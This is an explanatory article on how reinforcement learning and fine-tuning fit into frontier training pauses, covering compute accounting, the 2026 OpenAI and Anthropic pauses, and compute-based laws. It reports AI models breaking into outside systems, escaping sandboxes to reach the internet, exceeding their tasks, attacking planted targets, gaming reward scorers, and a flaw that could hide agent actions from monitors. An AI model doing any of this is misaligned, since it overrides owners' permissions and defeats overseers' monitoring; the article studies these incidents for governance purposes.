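# Reinforcement learning and fine-tuning under a pause on frontier AI training

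## How a frontier model is trained and what a pause could forbid

A frontier training pause is a voluntary or imposed halt to training that would advance the most capable AI models. Developers train these models in stages. The first and usually longest is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text and other data. All later training is called post-training. It includes fine-tuning, which is further training on a chosen set of examples or tasks, and reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and the developer adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. Anyone designing a pause has to specify which stages it stops, because post-training now produces much of the gain in capability and is also how companies fix and update products people already use.

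The best-known proposal for a pause does not distinguish between stages of training. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter published by the non-profit Future of Life Institute in March 2023, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4", then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It called for the pause to be "verifiable" but, as Fortune (2023) noted, did not explain how anyone would verify it. More than 30,000 people signed, but six months later The Guardian (2023) reported that the letter had not brought about a halt. The lack of a distinction between training stages mattered little at the time, but it matters a good deal now that companies have, in 2026, begun to pause parts of their own training.

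### The stages of training

A language model uses a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, to predict what comes next in a text. During pretraining, developers feed the model trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words). At each token the model predicts the next one, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to improve the prediction. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, pretraining takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model has absorbed a great deal of information, but it tends to continue text, so it may well follow a question with more questions instead of an answer.

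Supervised fine-tuning uses the same procedure on a much smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples, such as questions paired with good answers. It teaches the model how to respond. It can also teach the model a subject. For example, a developer might train a general model further on a large collection of radiological images.

In RL from human feedback, people compare several responses to the same request and mark which they prefer. Developers use these judgements to train a reward model, a second model that scores the outputs of the first, and RL then pushes the first model towards outputs with high scores. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which describes OpenAI's InstructGPT models, raters preferred the outputs of a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved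 without expensive retraining* (2023) estimates that the supervised fine-tuning used only about 0.1% of the pretraining compute and the reward-model stage about 0.2%. It also records little or no improvement on standard language tests. The tuning mostly changed which of its existing abilities the model used when responding to a request. According to OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), the InstructGPT models had become the default for the company's business customers by January 2022, so the product was already a post-trained model more than a year before the open letter.

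RL with verifiable rewards uses a program instead of human preferences to score a model's answers. The program compares a mathematical answer with the known solution, or runs code against tests. Developers use this method to make reasoning models, which work through long chains of thought before answering. The Chinese company DeepSeek applied it directly to a base model and published the details in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). During the run, the model's accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its answers grew steadily longer.

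Researchers disagree about whether RL sharpens skills that a model already has from pretraining or creates new ones. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, found some of both in small models trained on chess. On easy puzzles, RL mainly strengthened correct moves that the model already favoured. On hard puzzles, it brought out correct moves that had been nearly absent before, though it also reinforced wrong moves. Chess is very different from a frontier model's work, but the result counts against the view that RL only refines existing skills.

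In practice the stages overlap and repeat. DeepSeek built the finished R1 by fine-tuning on a few thousand examples, running RL, fine-tuning again and running RL a second time. Sources also differ on where pretraining ends. The report *Olmo 3* (2025), on a family of fully open models, lists supervised fine-tuning under post-training. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026), which measured the cost of building the same models, counts one round of supervised fine-tuning as part of the shared base. A ban on "pretraining" would need a definition that settles such cases.

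### One step of reinforcement learning

DeepSeek's run on the base model shows the mechanics. Each training step had three parts.

1. **Rollouts.** The system drew 32 questions, and the current model wrote 16 separate answers to each. That makes 512 rollouts, a rollout being one attempt at a task. Each could run to 32,768 tokens, and later in the run to 65,536.
2. **Scoring.** A program gave each rollout a reward for a correct final answer and another for the required format. DeepSeek used no reward model here, having found that during long runs a model tends to discover outputs that such a scorer rates highly without their being any good.
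3. **Weight update.** An algorithm changed the weights so that the better rollouts became more probable and the worse ones less so.

"Better" here means better than the other answers to the same question. If r is the reward of one rollout, its advantage is

A = (r − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group).

Suppose, leaving the format reward aside, that 4 of the 16 answers are right and earn 1, while the other 12 earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. When all 16 are right, or all 16 wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. RL therefore needs tasks that the model solves some of the time, and harder ones as it improves.

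Two mechanisms keep the process stable. One limits how far a single update can move the probabilities. The other penalises the model for drifting from an earlier copy of itself, called the reference model. DeepSeek replaced the reference model with the latest version every 400 steps, so the penalty slowed the drift but did not limit how far the model could move in total. The run took 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million rollouts.

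### Counting the compute

The usual measure of training is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, which is to say a single addition or multiplication. Passing one token through a model takes about 2 FLOP per parameter. Learning from that token takes about 6, because the algorithm must also work backwards through the model to find out how each weight should change. In models that use only part of their weights for any given token, the count covers the active parameters alone. With N active parameters and T tokens, Shen and colleagues give these approximations:

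- pretraining and supervised fine-tuning: 6 × N × T
- RL: 2 × N × T to generate the rollouts, plus 6 × N × T to train on them, or 8 × N × T in all

Training a model with 100 billion active parameters by RL on a trillion rollout tokens thus takes 8 × 10¹¹ × 10¹² = 8 × 10²³ FLOP. At 10,000 tokens per rollout, a trillion tokens is 100 million rollouts. Pretraining the same model on 15 trillion tokens, roughly what leading models used at the start of 2025, would take 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about eleven times as much. Developers publish little about the size of actual RL runs at the frontier.

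The factor of 8 depends on the method. Consulting a reference model adds 2, and *sGPO* (2026) also gives a total of 10 but warns that overheads push the real figure higher. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) gives 12 for a variant that recomputes the model's earlier probabilities in a separate pass, and only 2 for a training method that generates text but has no backward pass. Discarded rollouts matter more. If a developer has to sample R times to get one correct attempt, *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) multiplies the generation compute by R. In the earlier example, a developer who keeps one rollout in four and still trains on a trillion tokens would use 8 × 10²³ FLOP for generation and 6 × 10²³ for training. The total is 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but an auditor who looked only at the weight updates would miss the extra generation.

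FLOP counts can also understate how much hardware time RL takes. For the 32-billion-parameter reasoning version of Olmo 3, the formulas put RL at roughly half a percent of pretraining, based on 18.7 billion RL tokens and 5.5 trillion pretraining tokens. Yet Morrison and colleagues measured about 97,000 GPU-hours (hours of one chip's time) for the post-training specific to that version, which is nearly 9% of the 1.12 million used for the base model. The chips that updated the weights were idle about three quarters of the time, waiting for rollouts. Generating those rollouts took 87% of the energy in this part of the training, and the work is functionally the same as serving answers to customers, so it is hard to tell RL from ordinary product traffic by monitoring the hardware.

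### Three possible scopes

The letter's phrase "more powerful than GPT-4" refers to capability. A few days later, the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) restated the request as a pause on models "larger than GPT-4" and suggested that it could apply to training runs above some threshold of computation. The justification was that most researchers then regarded training computation as a good proxy for a model's power. While computation was a good proxy, it made little difference whether a pause restricted pretraining, size or capability.

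It holds less well now. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, argued that rules based on the scale of pretraining would miss capability that developers gained by other means. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that more pretraining still improves models, so Caputo overstated his case in suggesting that pretraining might be reaching its limits. But the report also finds that improvements increasingly come from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted on Simon Willison's weblog, described 2025 as a year of similar-sized models and much longer RL runs, with RL taking up compute that laboratories had meant for pretraining. The three readings of the letter would now lead to different pauses.

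**A pause on pretraining only** would forbid developers to pretrain new frontier models but let them keep training the ones they have. This option would disrupt products the least, but it would still allow the kind of training that has recently been increasing capability. Olmo 3 is a small-scale example. After releasing it, its developers extended their best RL run by 21 days on 224 chips, with no new pretraining, and the result, Olmo 3.1 Think, became their flagship model.

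A pause could forbid **all training above a size**, but the effect depends on whether the size refers to a single run or to all the compute that ever went into the model (existing laws have their own answers to this). Under a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP per run, the RL example above is allowed at 8 × 10²³, reaches the limit if the developer uses a reference model, and exceeds it if the developer discards most rollouts. If the same limit applies to total compute, a model that took 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to pretrain is over it before anyone fine-tunes it, so even the smallest fix by fine-tuning would be forbidden. Experiments are also a problem for a per-run limit, because many small runs can add up to a large programme without any of them reaching it. Morrison and colleagues found that trials, failed runs and other development work took 82% of the GPU-hours in the Olmo 3 project, and more than 91% in the post-training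 stages.

A pause could forbid **any training that raises frontier capability**, which is the scope closest to the letter's wording. The 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute later promoted, similarly calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence and doesn't specify a stage or size of training. A ban on raising frontier capability would cover both RL and pretraining, but would allow training that only helps a weaker model catch up. It would be hard to apply because nobody can be certain how a training run will change a model until the run is over and someone has tested the result. The rule would therefore need forecasts beforehand, tests afterwards and a decision about how much improvement counts.

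The letter called for developers to continue making existing systems more accurate, safe and robust. How much of that work a pause would allow depends on its scope.

| Product work | Pretraining only | All training above a size | Anything that raises frontier capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bug fixes | Continue | Continue if the limit applies to each run; stop if it applies to the model's whole history | Continue if tests find no relevant gain |
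| Refusals of harmful requests | Continue | As for bug fixes | Continue alone; doubtful in a run that also trains reasoning |
| Customer fine-tuning | Continues | As for bug fixes, since most such runs are small | Depends on the customer's task |
| New tools | Continue | Software connections continue; RL on tool use may exceed the limit | At risk where the tool extends what the best models can do |

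Some repairs would be easy to allow under any sensible rule. DeepSeek's first reasoning model mixed languages within a single answer, so for the next version the company added a reward for keeping to one. This made the answers easier to read but the model slightly worse at its tasks. A capability-based pause would allow this fix, even though it was RL on a frontier model. Training a model to refuse harmful requests is harder to separate from training that makes it more capable. The second RL stage in *DeepSeek-R1* trained mathematics, coding and logic throughout its 1,700 steps, and added rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness in the last 400. A developer could run the safety part separately, but an exemption for "safety training" that covered DeepSeek's whole stage would have allowed the reasoning training too.

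Developers continually fine-tune deployed systems to keep them current, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* observes that capabilities can accumulate over successive rounds. A pause whose rules compare each update only with the previous one could therefore permit a large gain through a series of small ones.

A company can connect a model to a new tool, such as a search engine or a database, with ordinary software and without changing the model's weights. Training the model to use the tool well is often done with RL, and the rollouts grow longer as the model acts, reads the result and acts again. A ban on training would apply to this RL but not to the connection, even when the connection alone lets the system do something it could not do before.

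## What the pauses of 2026 stopped and what they let continue

OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some of their training twice in the second half of 2026. The broadest pause was OpenAI's in September, which halted training of its most capable models for about 11 days. The other three applied only to particular stages or kinds of training. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning both times. Anthropic stopped part of its reinforcement learning in August and postponed the pretraining of its next model in November. Nearly everything known about these decisions comes from the two companies, directly or through press reports of their announcements. METR and Redwood Research, which appear in the last column of the table, are independent AI safety organisations. "Inference" means running a model rather than training it.

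| Pause | Dates | What stopped | What continued | Condition for resuming | Who checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, announced 18 August | Two weeks, exact dates unpublished; largest RL run on hold until 28 August | RL on the latest models intended for release | Smaller training runs, evaluations, customer products | Stricter isolation and monitoring, more evidence of alignment | OpenAI |
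| OpenAI, September | About 20 September to 1 October | Training, evaluation and tool-using inference of its most capable models | Security tests by AI agents; otherwise unclear | Repairs, better monitoring, no internet access | OpenAI; METR and Redwood found flaws but had not verified the repairs |
| Anthropic, disclosed 31 August | "Several weeks" after incidents in July | Higher-risk RL environments for unreleased models | Apparently RL in other environments; product releases | A new detection system, or manual review | Anthropic; METR review of the incidents at the planning stage |
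| Anthropic, disclosed 30 November | November to January at the earliest | Pretraining of the next model | Smaller-scale research; RL on existing models unclear | Anthropic's own satisfaction with its progress on safety and security | Anthropic; no known outside check of the delay |

### OpenAI in August

During an internal test in July, several OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes the response. OpenAI immediately stopped all research-cluster jobs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access, then reviewed each job to decide whether it could safely restart. It also stopped RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and put its largest planned frontier RL run on hold.

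OpenAI had a second reason for the pause. On 7 August it determined that Astra, an unreleased model that had no part in the break-in, might have "Critical" cyber capability under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. OpenAI then paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet its new security requirements. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the framework committed the company to pausing development at that level until it had worked out further safeguards. In August, OpenAI was therefore at least partly applying a rule it had already written, and it told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically".

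Whether OpenAI paused a run seems to have depended on whether the systems around it met the new security requirements, rather than on the run's size, so a compute cap would have stopped a different set of runs. On 18 August OpenAI was holding back its largest run and continuing with smaller ones, because it wanted to study the models' behaviour and test its safeguards at small scale first. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that the company had restarted the large run on 28 August but was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

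Fortune reported that other research and customer-facing product work continued throughout. The disruption inside the research division was larger than "two weeks" suggests. On 18 August, a significant number of Astra jobs were still waiting for engineers to move them to more secure systems, with priority given to safety and alignment work. Mia Glaese, who leads that work at OpenAI, told TIME that month, "We are very far from everything running back to normal," according to Forkast.

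Permanent monitoring was one of the conditions for resuming. OpenAI now requires it for every RL run and evaluation in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, uses tools. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at each token and pass suspicious cases to slower, more thorough automated investigators. If an alert suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary and staff cannot rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses compute equal to roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored. By the FLOP formula given earlier, generating rollouts takes a quarter of an RL run's compute, so monitoring at that rate would add about 5% to the run's compute, and more if the developer discards many rollouts.

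OpenAI did not publish a score that the large run had to reach before it could restart, but it did publish some evidence about Astra's behaviour. In one evaluation, OpenAI gave models very difficult hacking tasks and placed tempting targets in the surrounding security infrastructure, to see whether they would attack those instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to reach the targets in 56% of tests, and Astra in none. This is encouraging about Astra, but the runs that OpenAI held back longest were for future versions of Astra, and a good result for one version does not show how the next will behave after more RL.

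### OpenAI in September

A little over three weeks after the large run restarted, an OpenAI research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet. In response, OpenAI halted training, evaluation and tool-using inference of its most capable models. The Insider's Russian-language report *OpenAI возобновила обучение самых мощных ИИ-моделей, отключив их от интернета* adds that this happened shortly after news that OpenAI's agents had gone beyond their tasks while collecting data from US government websites.

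Sources differ on the date. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying that it resumed RL training and internal inference on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, which puts the start on 20 September. NDTV, using a syndicated report, dates the incident to 2 September. If both dates were right, OpenAI would have waited 18 days after the incident before stopping anything, so it is more likely that the syndicated copy dropped the zero from "20".

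The incident affects how far to trust the August restart. In August OpenAI wrote that it had designed its new network controls so that compromising a single workload would not be enough to reach the internet. It was still introducing these controls then, and it has not published enough to show whether the September model was running under them. Even so, OpenAI had judged its own systems ready for its largest RL run, and within a month it had to stop again because of the kind of weakness it had set out to remove.

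Before resuming for the second time, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and configuration mistakes in OpenAI's own services, and used them to escape their sandboxes (isolated computing environments), move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws, barred internet access for frontier training and restarted. A strict ban on inference with tools would have prevented this test, because an agent cannot look for a way out without tools. The press reports do not identify the models OpenAI used. They may have been less capable ones outside the pause, but anyone writing such a rule for the whole industry would have to decide whether to permit such tests and with which models.

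The public learned of the restart on 23 October, three weeks after it happened. A day earlier, METR and Redwood had reported on a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems from earlier in the year. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), they found several new vulnerabilities, one of which agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had since patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood said they had not verified this.

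### Anthropic in August

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cyber evaluations. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reported that the company had paused some cyber evaluations and, for several weeks, its higher-risk RL environments for unreleased models. An RL environment is a set of tasks, tools and scoring rules used to train a model. During the pause Anthropic built a classifier, a program that detects when a model tries to probe or escape its environment, and adapted it so that training would not teach the model to evade it. By 31 August most RL had resumed, but some high-risk environments still needed human review and others needed an updated classifier.

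This was the most selective of the four pauses. A developer who can switch off individual environments can stop a model from practising attacks on computer networks while it keeps practising mathematics. The pause's scope is hard for outsiders to judge because "higher-risk" was Anthropic's own category, and the company did not report how much of its RL fell into it. Its statement that "the majority of RL has resumed" suggests that the pause may have affected many more than a few environments.

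The largest interruption to product work in these cases came earlier, in April, and had little to do with limits on training. Anthropic began a company-wide effort to improve security. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. That month it also froze all changes to its production RL environments, for about four weeks, while it rebuilt the software behind them. Engineers are in short supply, so a pause that requires a lot of security work can delay products even if it permits every kind of product fine-tuning.

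The timing of the announcements shows how little outsiders can infer from a company's public position. When OpenAI announced its pause on 18 August, Anthropic responded that its guardrails prevented the kind of misaligned behaviour that might require such a step, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Yet by the account Anthropic published on 31 August, it had paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks after the July incidents, so that pause was probably still under way or only just over when it responded to OpenAI's. Reports of Anthropic's pause, such as Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), were based on the company's own blog post.

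### Anthropic in November

Anthropic's second pause applied to pretraining, a different stage of training. On 30 November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security for its next generation of models than it had reached so far. The company would use the time mainly to protect the model's weights better and to improve its alignment. He added that no incident, nor any credible concern about one, had prompted the decision.

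According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. The company had also recently paused the general release of new frontier models. Neither measure applied to existing products.

Exame's *Dona do Claude adia treinamento da próxima geração de IA* (2026), a Brazilian report, mentions that smaller-scale internal research continues. Profile's *Anthropic отложит подготовку новой ИИ-модели минимум на шесть недель*, a Russian report, adds from Amodei's notes to the essay that this research will let Anthropic make up part of the lost time, though far from all of it. A six-week delay therefore sets Anthropic back by less than six weeks of progress, but Amodei did not quantify the difference in the passages that the press has reported.

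It is unclear whether Anthropic continued RL on its existing models. Amodei's passage on the delay mentions only pretraining, and the press reports do not settle the question. The indirect evidence is mixed. In *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Mathur reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff, mostly from its RL, pretraining and inference teams, to alignment, security and monitoring, and was moving more than 100 others. But Mathur also reports that the company was improving its RL environments, which would help with any RL it ran during or after the delay. "Smaller-scale" work could include RL runs on existing models, which are the runs that matter most for a pause confined to pretraining.

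### The 14-day wait

In the same essay, Amodei announced that after training a model that "advances the frontier", Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research aimed at improving the capabilities of future models. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, describes the wait as an experiment and a small first step towards preventing full recursive self-improvement, in which each model builds a better successor without human guidance. Amodei is concerned that a new model could otherwise begin work on the next generation immediately. He recommended that legislation require an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, and said that Anthropic may lengthen its own.

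The 14-day wait restricts only capability research with the new model, so Anthropic can go on training successors with the help of its older models and can begin safety research with the new model at once. The effect on RL depends on how Anthropic interprets "research". Using the new model to write practice tasks for its successor, or to score the successor's rollouts, would seem to count. Further RL on the new model itself might not, because Anthropic would be improving the model rather than using it as a researcher. The published descriptions do not resolve this, and Anthropic also decides for itself which models advance the frontier.

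### Why the companies stopped different stages

OpenAI's pauses differed from Anthropic's November delay because the companies were responding to different dangers. During RL for agents, a model runs code, uses tools and makes thousands of attempts at a task, so it can do damage before training is over. OpenAI had already seen its models break out of a test, so it stopped the work in which they could act. In pretraining, a model only predicts text and takes no actions. The danger comes from the more capable model that results, because someone might steal its weights and its behaviour might be harder to control in later stages. Amodei gave reasons of this second kind, and given those reasons it makes sense to delay the start of pretraining until the safeguards are ready.

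Each choice would leave a large gap in a general pause. Anthropic's delay is close to the pretraining-only pause described earlier, and would have the same weakness if RL on existing models continued. OpenAI's August pause was almost the reverse. The company did not list pretraining among the work it had stopped, so it may have kept producing new base models that were ready for RL as soon as the pause ended. The scope of OpenAI's September halt is less clear, because the reported statements refer to "training" without separating the stages. At either company, stopping one stage could free chips and staff for the other.

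As soon as Anthropic's delay became public, a user named Archimedes, commenting on StanislavKrym's LessWrong post, asked whether the company had simply finished pretraining some next-generation models and would now spend the time and compute on post-training "as part of a natural cycle rather than a meaningful pause". Other users replied that Anthropic would lose a great deal of trust for a small gain if it were caught pretending, that an employee would probably expose it, and that moving so many researchers to safety work was a sacrifice in itself. The last argument is the strongest, because the transfers took people away from RL as well as from pretraining, but it doesn't settle how the compute was used. To do that, Anthropic would have to show how much compute it spent on each stage before and during the delay. Neither it nor OpenAI has published such figures.

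Product releases are a poor substitute for those figures. Anthropic released a new model, Claude Fable 5.1, at about the time it disclosed its August pause. In *Anthropic has some alignment problems* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says he is fairly sure that the company had finished training the model some time before and had spent the last few weeks clearing it for release. If so, a pause in training would take time to affect what customers receive, and a short one might have no noticeable effect. Mowshowitz does not regard any of this as a pause in the campaigners' sense, which would be much broader and longer. He thinks both companies stopped the work they could not trust until they had precautions in place. Of Anthropic's two measures in August, he considers the pause on RL environments the important one and probably by far the more expensive.

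Both companies also had commercial reasons to appear careful. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, notes that each was reportedly preparing to go public at a valuation of $1 trillion or more, and that they seemed to be competing to look more attentive to safety without slowing down so much that they lost customers. Their stated reasons could still be true, since the incidents did happen and OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". But we cannot tell from a company's own account how much further its models would have advanced without the pause, or therefore how much the pause achieved.

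Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who now works on AI standards, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down". The companies say they want something similar. More than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies had already signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to help build a mechanism for slowing development if necessary, and OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it. Amodei still opposes a complete halt. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, because the benefits are large, and because he believes developers can build it safely. Mowshowitz replies on his weblog, thezvi, that Amodei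 does not explain that last belief and should say whether he would favour an indefinite pause if every relevant developer, including those in China, took part.

Independent evaluators inside the companies could in principle check claims of this kind. Anthropic has committed to giving them access like an employee's, agreed in October to have METR assess its models and safety practices, and has begun working with such evaluators. Mowshowitz welcomes the commitment but thinks the companies have not fully kept it, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property. METR reported in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, but no one has reported that METR or any other evaluator examined which training runs Anthropic stopped.

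## How laws count compute spent after pretraining

OpenAI and Anthropic decided for themselves which training to stop in 2026, but lawmakers have had to write definitions that apply to every developer. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois all define the most powerful AI models by the compute used to train them, including compute used after pretraining. Their laws differ on who becomes responsible when one company further trains another's model, and they don't define some of the largest items in an RL budget. The laws require developers of covered models to meet duties such as reporting and risk assessment, but developers that do so may continue training.

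### The European Union

The EU applies two compute thresholds under its AI Act. CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* explains that the European Commission generally treats a model as "general-purpose" if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate text, audio, images or video. Under Article 51 of the Act, a model whose training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to pose systemic risk. Its provider, the company that develops it and puts it on the market, then has further duties unless it rebuts the presumption.

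The lower figure comes from guidelines that the Commission published on 18 July 2025. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), an earlier draft suggested 10²², and the guidelines are likely to change again as the technology does. The guidelines are not binding, but Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* says the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

The 10²⁵ threshold applies to cumulative compute. Recital 111 of the Act, an explanatory passage that creates no duties, describes this as the compute for all activities meant to improve the model's capabilities before deployment. Its examples are pretraining, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data (training material written by a model), so the total includes some compute that never updates a weight. RL is not among the examples, but it fits the description, and rollouts are much like synthetic data because a model generates them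 for a model to learn from.

RL alone can take a pretrained model over the compute threshold. The 100-billion-parameter model in the earlier example took 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to pretrain, just under the threshold. One RL run of a trillion rollout tokens would bring the total to 9.8 × 10²⁴, and a second would take it over the threshold, to 1.06 × 10²⁵.

The Commission's guidelines also cover when an updated model counts as a new one. A model begins with its large pretraining run and remains the same model whatever the same provider does to it afterwards, before or after release. The provider's duties carry over to each later version. Once the model is above 10²⁵ FLOP, no amount of further RL by that provider changes its classification.

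The guidelines treat training by another company differently. Under Recital 97, a company may fine-tune a general-purpose model into a new one, but the recital does not specify when that company becomes the new model's provider (Mondaq, *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General Purpose AI Models*). The Commission considers the company a provider if its modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (WilmerHale, *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, 2025). Its indicative criterion is whether the modification used more than one third of the original model's training compute.

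A company that fine-tunes someone else's model often doesn't know how much compute was used to train it. In that case, fixed thresholds apply. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* gives these as one third of 10²⁵ FLOP (about 3.3 × 10²⁴) for a model with systemic risk and one third of 10²³ FLOP for other general-purpose models. A new provider's duties normally cover only its own modification, for which it must document the additional data and compute. If the original model poses systemic risk, the new provider must meet all the systemic-risk duties, including notifying the Commission.

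The one-third criterion uses compute as a proxy for how much a model has changed, which works poorly for fine-tuning. InstructGPT's supervised fine-tuning used about 0.1% of the pretraining compute, so a company could repeat fine-tuning on that scale hundreds of times before reaching one third. Because the criterion is only indicative, the Commission could still find a significant change below it, but the company would have no numerical threshold for judging when that might happen.

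### The United States before 2025

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold that American states still use. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* notes that Illinois later mirrored it. The order had no separate threshold for fine-tuning. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. A more recent federal order sets up a voluntary regime for "frontier models" without a compute threshold. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, that order leaves the definition of the term to the director of the National Security Agency.

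In 2024, California's legislature tried to set a separate threshold for fine-tuning. SB 1047 covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million. It also covered models made by fine-tuning one of these with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations at a cost above $10 million. Below that level, the result was a "derivative" and the original developer's duties extended to it, so the threshold determined who was responsible for the model. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, then signed SB 53 a year later, on 29 September 2025. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes SB 53 as less strict.

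### California's single total

SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, applies one compute threshold to pretraining and later training combined. Its text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a broadly trained, general model whose training used more than 10²⁶ operations. That total includes the original training run and any later "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to an existing model. A developer therefore can't stay under the threshold by dividing its training into many runs.

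All frontier developers must publish a short transparency report when they release a frontier model, and must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. Developers that, together with their affiliates, have more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a safety framework, and must regularly send the state summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally.

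The act requires a new transparency report when a developer releases a "substantially modified" version of an existing model. It does not define the phrase, but each large developer must describe in its framework how it decides whether a model has changed enough to qualify. That may be good enough for a disclosure law, but a pause on the same terms would let each company decide which of its own updates the pause covers.

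### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature first passed it, covered models that used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million in compute (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI safety and education act*, 2025). It did not mention fine-tuning or RL. It defined compute cost as the cost of the "final training run", so it was unclear whether a developer had to add the cost of a long RL run to that of pretraining or could count only one of them.

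That version did cover a model distilled from a frontier model if the new model's compute cost exceeded $5 million. It defined distillation only as supervised learning in which a larger model, or its output, helps to train a smaller one with similar capabilities. RL in which the larger model only scored the smaller one's attempts might not have counted.

New York later dropped the distillation rule. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 but objected in a memorandum that it would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports, and said she had agreed changes with the legislature. The amendment she signed on 27 March 2026, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repealed the first text and adopted California's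 counting rule almost word for word. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) confirms that both the dollar threshold and the distillation clause are gone. The amendment gave New York an explicit rule on RL, but after the act takes effect on 1 January 2027, it will cover a distilled model only if the model's own total exceeds 10²⁶ operations.

Illinois uses the same counting rule in SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. It is the first state law to require independent safety audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and large developers must have safety frameworks and annual audits in place a year later.

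The Illinois legislature considered a rule on modified models and dropped it. An *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), filed on 19 May, provided that a company would not count as the frontier developer of a version of its model made by an unaffiliated person. That person would count as the frontier developer only if they met the definition with respect to the new version. Two days later, a further amendment deleted both provisions without giving a reason. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* records that the Senate adopted the two amendments on the same day.

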